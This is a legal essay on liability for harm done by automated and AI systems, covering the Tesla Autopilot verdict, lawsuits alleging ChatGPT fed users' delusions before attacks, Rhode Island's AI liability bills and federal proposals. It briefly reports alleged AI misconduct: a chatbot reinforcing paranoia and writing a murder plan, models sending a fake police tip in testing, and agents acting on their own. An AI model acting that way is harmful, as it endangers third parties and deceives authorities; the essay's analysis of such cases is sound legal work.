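Under comparative fault, a jury assigns a percentage of the blame to everyone who contributed to an accident, and an injured person's damages shrink by his or her own percentage. Suppose an injury causes $400,000 in damages, and the jury puts 70% of the blame on the owner and 30% on the maker. If the owner was the one hurt, he would collect $120,000 in some states but nothing in most, which bar claims by anyone who bears more than half of the blame.

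The child's own share of the blame is zero, so her damages aren't reduced, but she still has to collect them. Under several liability, the owner and the maker each owe her only their own percentage. Under joint liability, which American lawyers usually call "joint and several", she can collect the full amount from either, and whoever pays more than their share can try to recover the excess from the other. Some states impose joint liability only on a defendant with a large share of the blame, such as half.

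If the owner has no money or insurance, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Maker pays | Child goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| Joint liability | $400,000 | $0 |
| Joint liability only for a defendant with at least half of the blame | $120,000 | $280,000 |

Makers object that joint liability makes them pay for other people's carelessness whenever they are the only ones with money. That is unfair, but somebody has to bear the owner's unpaid share, and the child should be the last person to bear it. The percentages also measure blame, not how much of the injury each party caused. If a better sensor would have stopped the mower, the maker's failure to fit one caused the loss of the child's whole foot, even though the maker bears only 30% of the blame.

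Several liability also weakens the maker's reason to fit that sensor. In the earlier example, the sensor costs $40 and cuts the expected harm per mower from $120 to $40. A maker that expects to pay 30% of the damages would expect to pay only $36 per mower without the sensor, so leaving it out is cheaper even if fitting it would end the maker's liability. Under joint liability, if the owner has no money, the sensor reduces the maker's expected damages by at least $80. Joint liability therefore works much like residual-manufacturer liability, under which the maker pays what the owner cannot, except that the child must first prove a defect.

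### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how an American court divides blame when the victim is a bystander. George McGee owned a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019 he was using it on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

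The facts in *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) help both sides. McGee, the driver, admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and it neither braked nor warned him about any of them. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds and about 150 feet before the crash. McGee was looking at the floor and was unlikely to notice it.

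Tesla wrote in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere. According to Tesla's records, the system had given McGee 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, many less than ten minutes apart. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and setting off again on Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on his final trip. This is strong evidence that McGee was a careless driver, but Tesla had collected it before the crash and had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

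A connected mower could create the same problem for its maker. Records of 23 trips over the boundary would suggest that the owner ignored the danger, but also that the maker could have known about it. The maker would then find it hard to argue that the owner's carelessness was unforeseeable.

### Whether the driver was the only cause

The driver had settled a separate case with the plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, so only Tesla was on trial. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, Fortune (2025) reported. That left the claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers better and designed the car to brake for the Tahoe.

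Tesla wanted the judge to rule that McGee was the sole cause of the accident. She refused, because under Florida law an accident can have several legal causes, and none of them has to be the main one. McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. The plaintiffs' experts said that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have been paying more attention if Tesla had dealt with that danger.

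The experts could not be certain, and one of them, Mary Cummings, accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. After the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the experts had only speculated and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It said McGee was driving the car himself, because he had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped for him.

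Tesla's argument is strongest on emergency braking. It had designed the brakes to respond only to vehicles ahead in the same lane, because a car that brakes for everything beside the road will often brake unnecessarily. The plaintiffs' other expert never firmly concluded that the brakes should have responded to the Tahoe.

Tesla's defense is weaker on where Autopilot could operate. Tesla said that no comparable car in 2019 had all the features the experts wanted. But Autopilot already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so the car could evidently tell road types apart. Tesla replied that McGee would have crashed even if Autopilot had been unavailable off highways. That is possible, but most drivers know they can't safely search the floor for long while steering.

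Tesla also warned that large awards would discourage makers from adding safety features, since any such feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. This is a serious objection to making a company pay whenever a driver relies too heavily on a helpful system. The objection is weaker when the maker knows which drivers rely too heavily on the system and can lock them out for longer.

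### How the jury divided the damages

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), $59 million of this was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents. The rest was for Angulo.

| | Full amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
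| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Under several liability, Tesla pays only its own share of the compensation. McGee's share is $86.4 million, which hardly any driver could pay, and the plaintiffs had already settled their claim against him. Tesla saved $1.29 million for every percentage point of blame it could shift to McGee, who was not in court to object.

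The division of blame would have mattered far more if McGee, the driver, had been the one hurt. The jury found him 67% responsible, and in most states a driver with that share of the blame would have collected nothing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver.

Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and are added to compensation. In this case they greatly changed Tesla's incentives by raising what it would pay from a third of the value of the harm to nearly twice that value. Joint liability would have made Tesla responsible for $129 million, less any credit for McGee's settlement, which is much closer to the value of the harm than either figure.

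### The dispute over punitive damages

Tesla argues that Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for recklessness comparable to manslaughter. It says its warnings were clear, its design met or exceeded industry standards, and a Florida appeals court had already rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025) on almost identical evidence. The plaintiffs pointed to the company's marketing. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla aired a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", though there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

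Tesla's handling of the crash data may have influenced the punitive damages. Cummings said on a podcast after the verdict that the jury understood these damages to be for a cover-up of the data. According to Tesla, which attached a transcript to its motion, the judge had found no bad faith and had ruled that the issue was irrelevant to punitive damages. If Cummings was right, the jurors punished Tesla for something they should have disregarded. One witness's impression is weak evidence of what the jurors thought, but it is a reason to be more sceptical of the $200 million in punitive damages than of the finding of a defect.

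The size of the punitive award also depends on how the court treats McGee's share. According to Michigan Public (2025), the two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, but disagreed about whether that meant Tesla's share or the full amount. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would cut Tesla's total to about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so the $200 million punitive award would stand.

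Tesla also argued that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of compensation it owes. If the judge had accepted this and reduced the figure for the plaintiffs' losses to $69 million, as Tesla asked, the company would have owed about $46 million in all. Fortune (2025) reported after the verdict that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the court not to impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).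 The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) focuses on the punitive award and argues that the company did nothing reprehensible.

The business groups have a point that a jury should hesitate before calling a whole industry's practice defective. But if a maker could escape liability because no rival had fitted a safety feature, bystanders would get no protection until one company added it. Buyers give makers little reason to go first, as with robot mowers.

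The driver's conduct could still defeat a bystander's claim in a more extreme case than McGee's. In Texas, a Tesla driver crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee had pressed his no more than a fifth of the way, and his car was still steering itself. A maker can argue much more convincingly that the driver was the only cause if the driver had taken over completely.

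### When a user attacks someone

McGee did not mean to hit anyone, but several lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, concern people who allegedly used it before deliberately attacking someone else.

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Connecticut with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. Police said he beat and strangled her in August 2025 and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025).

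Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate case in federal court. One of the people behind it alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg his mother was trying to kill him, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of the state case. Daily Journal (2026) reported that the judge refused on 13 April 2026 because he doubted the state case would settle every issue. His ruling did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty or caused either death.

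The estates of Soelberg and his mother both claim strict liability and negligence over the same chatbot. OpenAI could argue that Soelberg's own acts should reduce or defeat his estate's claim, as a careless driver's acts would. It could not make that argument against his mother's estate, because nobody accuses her of any fault. But her estate has to show that a company's responsibility for a chatbot extends to someone its user kills.

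A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The strength of the company's defence depends on what the user typed and how the chatbot replied. A company can hardly foresee an attack from a few ordinary factual questions. Its defence is much weaker if the allegations in the lawsuit covered by Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* are true. According to the suit, ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him and get away with it. A plan to kill a particular person gives the company's systems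 evidence of both what the user intends and who is in danger.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Adams's estate would benefit if the court treated ChatGPT as a product, because it would not then have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

The most useful ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida decision that let claims over defects in a chatbot app proceed but dismissed some other claims. An AI system called a large language model (LLM) wrote the chatbot's replies, which the companies argued were speech protected by the First Amendment. According to Futurism, Judge Anne Conway replied that the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

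The lawyers who brought that case say the issue is whether the language model is a defective product that causes foreseeable harm to young people. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) calls the decision "truly historic". The decision helps injured users, but it does not establish a duty to people whom a user attacks. It was an early ruling on whether the case could continue, and the boy who died had used the chatbot himself.

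### Why a deliberate act is different

The law traditionally distinguishes careless acts from deliberate ones. If someone else's intentional crime comes between a defendant's mistake and the injury, a court may treat the crime as a superseding cause, which relieves the defendant of liability. But the defendant usually stays liable if the risk of that crime is what made the original conduct wrongful. Someone who leaves a gun with a man threatening to shoot his neighbour cannot easily avoid liability by arguing that the shooting was the man's own decision.

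This rule does little to help a carmaker when a driver looks for his phone, because driver-assistance systems exist partly to deal with inattention. A chatbot maker can argue that its product provides information and conversation, and that very few users commit murder. Adams's estate will presumably answer that encouraging a paranoid man's delusions creates exactly this danger. If the chatbot did persuade him that his mother was trying to kill him, his attack on her was deliberate but hardly independent of what the chatbot told him.

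The estate would still have to prove that the killing would not have happened without the chatbot. People with paranoid delusions killed relatives long before chatbots existed, just as drivers ran the stop sign on Card Sound Road without Autopilot. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had a second way to prove causation. If the car could have braked for the Tahoe, it would have prevented the collision whatever McGee was thinking. A chatbot cannot physically stop its user. If it refuses to discuss his plan, he can still carry it out, so the estate needs evidence about his state of mind. Records of his conversations could show his beliefs changing, but not what he would have believed without the chatbot.

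Some precautions also do more harm than others when they are applied to the wrong person. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of these attackers but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It will flag about 1,100 harmless people for each attacker it catches. Reporting all of them to the police would be a terrible policy, so OpenAI has a reasonable argument against a broad duty to warn. But harmless users lose very little when a chatbot declines to write a murder plan or to agree that someone's mother is a spy. A court could therefore reject a general duty to warn and still find a chatbot defective for helping with an attack.

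If a victim's family did win, the state's rule for dividing blame could matter more than it did in *Benavides*. States differ on whether a jury may compare a company's fault with an attacker's intentional crime. Suppose the jury may, and it sets damages at $400,000 and puts 90% of the blame on the attacker, who is in prison with no money. Under several liability, the family would collect $40,000 from the chatbot's maker, which might not cover the cost of bringing the case. Joint liability would let them collect the full $400,000. That would give the maker a strong reason to prevent such attacks, but would also make it pay all the damages for a crime the jury blamed mostly on someone else.

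## Drafting a liability rule for harm done by AI systems

When a driver drops his phone or a chatbot's user attacks someone, a jury can at least judge what a person did. But an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, can hurt a stranger even when its user was careful and meant no harm. The stranger can then sue only the developer, the company that trained the AI model, and must prove that the developer was negligent or that its software was a defective product.

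The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits of this kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the main American hacking law also requires proving intent, which is hard when an agent acts on its own.

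Stanciuc quotes law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law". This can happen if the developer took reasonable care, or if the developer was careless but the victim cannot prove it. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

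### Two bills from Rhode Island

Legislators in the Rhode Island General Assembly have twice proposed a rule for such cases, first in *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (H5224, 2025) and then in a broader 2026 bill of the same name (H8052). Both bills would make a developer pay for certain injuries no matter how careful it had been.

| | H5224 (2025) | H8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and products derived from them | Any AI system |
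| Who can claim | Non-users | Anyone injured |
| What the system did | Something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it | The same |
| When the developer escapes | The user, or a company that modified the system, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | One of them intended the conduct, or it resulted from their negligence |
| What the two defences defeat | The new claim | The new claim and claims under existing law |

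A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue, such as assault or trespass. Neither bill applies to defamation.

Representative Lauren Carson sponsored both bills. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), she pointed to self-driving cars and the growing use of AI in finance and health care. Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored the Senate version of the 2025 bill, said it was about harm the user never intended and would give developers a reason to take precautions. According to the announcement, victims of such accidents are unlikely to have a claim against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

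The 2025 bill's thresholds confine it to a few very large developers. They also leave a gap for models that another company has fine-tuned (trained further on new data). If the fine-tuning costs less than $1 million, the original developer generally remains responsible. If it costs more than $10 million and uses enough computing power, the company that did it becomes a developer too. A copy that cost $5 million to fine-tune fits neither description. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, though a court might still find that the bill covers such a copy as one "combined with other software".

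The 2026 bill improves the rule about users. Under the 2025 version, the developer is not liable if the user could reasonably have anticipated the system's conduct, even if the user could have done nothing sensible about it. A developer could therefore avoid liability by printing a manual that lists every conceivable mishap. Under the 2026 version, a warning protects the developer only if the user was careless to ignore it.

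Neither bill became law in 2025. A committee recommended holding the Senate version for further study in March, and it died in June, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). The House version, H5224, cannot have passed either, because the 2026 bill, H8052, would add a section to state law with the same number and subject. H8052 went to the House Judiciary Committee in February 2026, and business groups wrote to oppose it a month later.

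### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Courts already hold employers liable for their employees' careless acts at work, even if the employers hired and trained them well. The Rhode Island bills would treat developers much the same way. A victim would not have to find the error in the software or show that the developer should have caught it. If a mower drove at a crouching child because its camera had classified her as a bush, the jury would only have to decide whether a person who mowed that way would have been careless.

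Comparing a device with a careful person is easy for mowing and driving, because jurors know how a careful person does both. It is harder for tasks that no person performs, such as checking millions of payments a second. A jury would have to imagine a human doing the job, and two juries might imagine very different people.

Many torts and crimes also depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. According to Stanciuc, the AI developer Anthropic has disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. Suppose a tip like that named an innocent woman and the police searched her home. If she sued the developer and had to prove that the sender knew the tip was false, the developer could argue that software does not know anything.

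Both bills rule out that argument. The jury would ask whether a person sending the same message in similar circumstances would probably have known it was false. If so, the jury would presume that the system had the required knowledge, and the developer would have to persuade the jury otherwise. The developer might do so by showing that the system had received the false story from a database it had good reason to trust. This presumption matters less for the mower, because the child's family can usually rely on negligence, which does not require intent.

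The 2026 bill would have an odd result if the developer was also the user, as it may be during a test. The new claim would fail if the false tip resulted from the developer's own negligence as a user. The woman could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but she would have to prove that the developer was careless. The drafters could avoid this by applying the exclusion only to users other than the developer.

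### Defences that reach too far

Both bills give the developer a defence if its system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. They also give it a defence for a "capabilities failure", where the system performed less well than its user intended or reasonably expected but did nothing that would be negligent, tortious or criminal in a human. For example, a company might use an AI agent to look for security holes in its software. If the agent misses a hole that a competent human expert would also have missed, and criminals use that hole to steal customers' data, the developer could call this a capabilities failure.

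In the 2025 bill, the defence for capabilities failures adds almost nothing. To win, a victim must already show that a human who behaved like the system would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. The developer must show the opposite to use the defence, so it fails whenever the victim has proved her case. The defence based on human care also overlaps with her case, although it may matter where a profession has its own standard, for example if the system reads medical scans.

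H8052 makes both "absolute" defences against liability, including liability "under the common law or existing statutes". They would still offer little protection against the new claim, but they could defeat older claims that do not depend on how a human would have behaved.

Suppose a toddler runs out from behind a hedge half a second before a robot mower reaches her. A careful person pushing a mower could not have stopped in time, but the robot would have stopped if its maker had included a $40 sensor. Under the risk-benefit test for a defective design, the family has a good argument, because the sensor costs less than the harm it prevents. H8052's sponsors proposed it to help injured people, but it would have taken away the family's existing claim by letting the maker win if the mower did as well as a careful human.

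The absolute defences could also protect a developer that behaved badly. If the maker had hidden test results showing that its mower reacted too slowly to children, the family might have an ordinary negligence claim. But both defences depend on how the *system* behaved, so the maker could escape liability without explaining why it hid the results.

A human standard gives developers a clear target, and a machine that is as careful as a careful person creates no more danger than the person it replaces. But machines can be much safer than people at some tasks. A robotic mower, for example, can react faster than anyone pushing a mower. If makers aren't liable for accidents a careful person would also have had, they have little reason to use that advantage.

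H8052's defences also refer to a "covered model", a term it took from the 2025 bill without the definition. Read strictly, the defences might not apply to any system. If a court used the old definition, only the largest developers could use the defences, and a small mower company would face the new liability with no defence. A court would more likely decide that "covered model" means any AI system under the bill, which would make the defences available to everyone. The legislature should settle the term's meaning before families have to pay for litigation over it.

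### The mower under each bill

Suppose the mower's maker trained a small navigation model with 10²² operations. That is one ten-thousandth of the threshold in the 2025 bill, H5224, so that bill would give the neighbour's child no new claim. H8052 has no computing threshold, so it probably applies to a mower whose software interprets camera images. It is less clear whether H8052 applies to an older mower that turns at random whenever it reaches a wire, because the bill defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to act.

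| Accident | H5224 (2025) | H8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The mower classifies the child as a bush, and the owner was careful | The family must use existing law | The maker pays the full $400,000 |
| The same accident results from the owner's carelessness | The family must use existing law | The family must use existing law |
| The child runs out too fast for a careful human to stop, but a $40 sensor would have stopped the mower | The family can argue that the design was defective | The maker has an absolute defence |

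Under H8052, if the owner is careless and has only $100,000, the child can collect that money but must prove a defect to get the rest from the maker. H8052's new claim works like the rule Guerra and colleagues proposed, under which the maker pays only if nobody else was careless. Under Hay and Spier's residual-manufacturer liability, the maker would pay the remaining $300,000. A short amendment could do this by making the developer liable for whatever a negligent user cannot pay.

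H5224 could still apply if the mower used a very large model from another company to recognize what was in front of it. A copy of such a model combined with other software counts as a derivative, so the child could claim against the model's developer. But the mower company would be an intermediary that had modified the system. If the mower company could reasonably have anticipated the accident, the developer would not be liable, and the child would have to sue the mower company under existing law.

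H5224 does not define "non-user" either. The child next door is plainly one. The owner's wife, who sometimes starts the mower but was sunbathing when it hit her, is a harder case. H8052 avoids the problem by letting anyone claim, but its absolute defences then apply to injured users, including users of chatbots, as well as to strangers.

### Whether developers can control how people use a model

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, opposed H8052, arguing that developers have "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses their models. A deployer is a business that puts an AI system to work, such as a hospital or a mower company. The coalition also argued that deployers are often better placed to understand the risks and monitor the results, and that whoever controls a step in the life of an AI system should be responsible for that step.

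The coalition described H8052 as covering harm to "non-users", a limit that the bill had dropped. Its letter is mostly a copy of one about H5224 from the year before. In the earlier letter, the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) praised a start-up by two Brown University students that uses AI for medical billing, but admitted that it was too small for the bill to cover. In 2026 the coalition repeated the praise and left out the admission. Under H8052, the students could well be developers if they have trained or fine-tuned a model.

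The objection about control is strongest for models that anyone can download, because their developers may never learn who is using them or for what. H8052 would apply to a student who publishes a free model as well as to a large company, whereas the new European directive exempts volunteers' free software. A developer that runs the model on its own computers has more control, because every request passes through its system and it can refuse dangerous ones or cut off a customer.

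H8052 partly addresses the coalition's concern by excusing the developer if the harm results from the negligence of a company that modified the system. But many deployers use a model without modifying it. A court could treat such a deployer as the user, but the bill would be better if it named deployers expressly. The coalition's principle also needs a limit, because a deployer controls where it uses a model but usually not how the model was trained. Making deployers responsible for every accident would give developers too little reason to fix faults in training.

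Developers and deployers can also divide the cost by contract. A developer could charge more for risky uses, or require the deployer to repay it for accidents caused by the deployer's carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has drafted a model bill that would void contracts forcing others to cover the liability of "frontier" developers, those that build the most advanced models. This would protect small businesses that have no power to negotiate. But it could stop a developer from recovering money from a large hospital chain that had ignored its safety instructions, which would weaken the chain's reason to follow them.

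A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) deals with shared control more directly. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers can be jointly liable, and each one's share depends on its contribution to the harm. The victim could then collect in full without waiting for the companies to settle who had controlled what.

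The coalition's 2025 letter also quoted Governor Gavin Newsom's reasons for his 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California AI bill. Newsom objected that the bill did not account for whether a developer's system was used in a high-risk setting. That objection is fair against a law that requires the same precautions everywhere, but it is much weaker against liability, because a developer whose model writes birthday cards will injure few people and owe very little in damages.

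### The case for strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care does not pay for the accidents that still happen. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. As with the mower, the agent's price would then leave out part of the harm, and businesses would use it too much.

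Jurors also struggle to judge some of the most important precautions. They can tell whether a company ran a standard test, but not whether it should have spent another year on safety research or kept the model off the market. A company that must pay for the harm whether or not jurors find it careless has a reason to make those judgments itself. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar point about regulation, arguing that developers should ask what would make their systems safe, not merely what would stop a state attorney general from proving they had broken their commitments.

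The commentary calls the effect on innovation the strongest objection to strict liability, and replies that developers would only be paying for the harm they cause. That reply is incomplete, because a developer may collect only a small part of the good its system does, while customers and the public get the rest. Suppose a system does $100 million of good and $30 million of harm to strangers, and the developer earns $20 million from it after its other costs. Releasing the system is worthwhile for society, but a developer that had to pay the full $30 million would lose money by releasing it, and so would keep it off the market.

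This is a drawback of strict liability, but it is not a good reason to make injured strangers bear the losses for everyone else's benefit. The government could subsidize especially useful systems. Developers could also raise their prices, since customers who get most of the benefit can often afford to cover more of the harm.

Weil endorsed H5224 as a "balanced, innovation-friendly bill" when its sponsors announced it. That description suits H5224, which is narrow in scope and excludes harm that users could have anticipated. It suits H8052 less well, because small companies would face liability for the first time and some victims would lose existing claims. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill preserves existing claims by adding a new one without displacing negligence or product liability. A legislature could amend H8052 to do the same by limiting its defences to the new claim.

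### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want a national rule, but they disagree about how much a victim should have to prove. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. That is close to a negligence rule, so a victim would still have to show what limits were reasonable.

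Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in 2025, would instead shield developers from liability if they published information about how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat (2025). That information might help professional customers choose a safer product, but it would do little for bystanders, who don't choose the product.

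The SAFE AI Act combines liability with regulation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of it on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. H5224 also concerns harm to strangers that the user did not intend. A mower with a small navigation model would probably fall outside the SAFE AI Act, which is about frontier AI.

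The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous model. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that no industry should police itself. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said developers should show that they have "done their homework" before people use their systems widely.

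Jacobs also called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could pass stronger protections. Rhode Island could then cover small developers that the federal act leaves out. A federal floor would also limit the damage from a bill like H8052, because a state's absolute defences could not normally defeat a claim under federal law. Victims of systems outside the federal act would still face those defences.

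### Insurance for developers

A right to compensation is worth little if the developer has no money. This matters more under a rule like H8052, which covers companies of every size, than under H5224, which covers only developers that have spent at least $10 million on a single model.

Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells an AI agent that has a 1% chance of doing $20 million of damage to strangers. A $50,000 test that finds half of the dangerous faults would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so it is worth running. But the start-up can lose no more than $2 million, so the test would reduce its expected payments by only $10,000, and the start-up would skip it.

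If the law required $20 million of insurance, a fair premium would be $200,000 without the test and $100,000 with it, so the start-up would save $100,000 by spending $50,000 on the test. Strangers would also receive full compensation. But insurers must be able to see how careful the firm has been, as Shavell's argument for compulsory cover requires.

Last year's accidents may be a poor guide to an AI system's risk this year, because a company can replace its model every few months. Outside inspections would help insurers assess that risk. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and insurers could ask to see what the auditors find. Small developers would need cheaper checks, perhaps standard tests like those for mowers.

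Insurers also depend on accidents happening separately. A thousand gardeners with ordinary mowers will not all have an accident on the same afternoon, but a faulty update could send a thousand robot mowers over their boundaries at once. An insurer could limit what it pays for any single fault. A law that requires insurance would have to set a minimum for that limit, high enough to cover ordinary accidents but low enough that insurers would still sell the policy.

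### Harm that no developer can pay for

Compulsory insurance helps much less with the largest risks. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe that does $500 billion of damage. Victims would recover at most ten cents per dollar lost, and probably less, because much of an AI company's value consists of expected profits that a catastrophe might wipe out. A $10 billion policy would make little difference to victims. It would not make the developer more careful either, since the developer already had more than $10 billion to lose.

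The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill concentrates on catastrophic harm. According to the purposes set out in its text, victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. That removes most of the legal obstacles to a claim, but a developer is most likely to run out of money after a catastrophe. The bill would work best for disasters that are large but still well within a big company's means.

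One way to increase the incentive is to make developers pay extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The Institute for Law & AI's commentary argues that developers should face consequences for limited harm if it suggests a catastrophe was reasonably likely. A court could impose the extra payment through punitive damages.

Suppose the developer has a 10% chance each year of a certain kind of accident. In 99 cases out of 100, the accident does $10 million of damage, and in the other case it becomes the $500 billion catastrophe. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve the risk of both, preventing about $250 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth taking. But the developer cannot pay more than $50 billion for a catastrophe, so the precaution would save it only about $25 million a year in expected damages, and the developer does not take it.

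To correct this, the court would add a charge to each of the smaller accidents. If q is the fraction of accidents that become catastrophes, H is the damage a catastrophe does and W is what the developer can pay, the charge should be

q(H − W)/(1 − q).

With the figures above, this comes to 0.01 × $450 billion/0.99, or about $4.5 billion. The developer could afford that, and the precaution would now save it the full $250 million a year.

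The charge is about 450 times the actual damage, which would make it hard to impose in court. Tesla is already contesting a far smaller multiple on appeal, and many courts would reject multiples well below 450. American states also often reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so a legislature would probably have to authorize this use of them.

Nobody would know the value of q with any confidence either. If one accident in 1,000 became a catastrophe instead of one in 100, the right charge would be about $450 million. Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about an event that has never happened, and the jury's choice between them would decide whether the charge, painful either way, ruined the developer.

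Large charges would also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents. Eastland reports that the White House task force has told companies to disclose incidents immediately, but it has not specified what will happen to those that don't. A law that charged for near misses would need heavy penalties for concealment and protection for employees who report it. Such a law would also do nothing about a system whose first accident was a very large one.

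A group of developers could instead agree, or be required, to contribute to a common fund after a catastrophe. Five companies worth $50 billion each could together pay at most $250 billion, half the damage in the example. Each company would have a reason to watch the others, but a rival's mistake could bankrupt it. The arrangement might be acceptable for a smaller disaster, where modest contributions could pay the victims in full.

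The government has to act before the largest accidents happen, because no payment afterwards will be large enough. The draft SAFE AI Act would give it some power to do so. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed. Most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. If liability is one of those measures, bystanders hurt in the meantime would still depend on state law.
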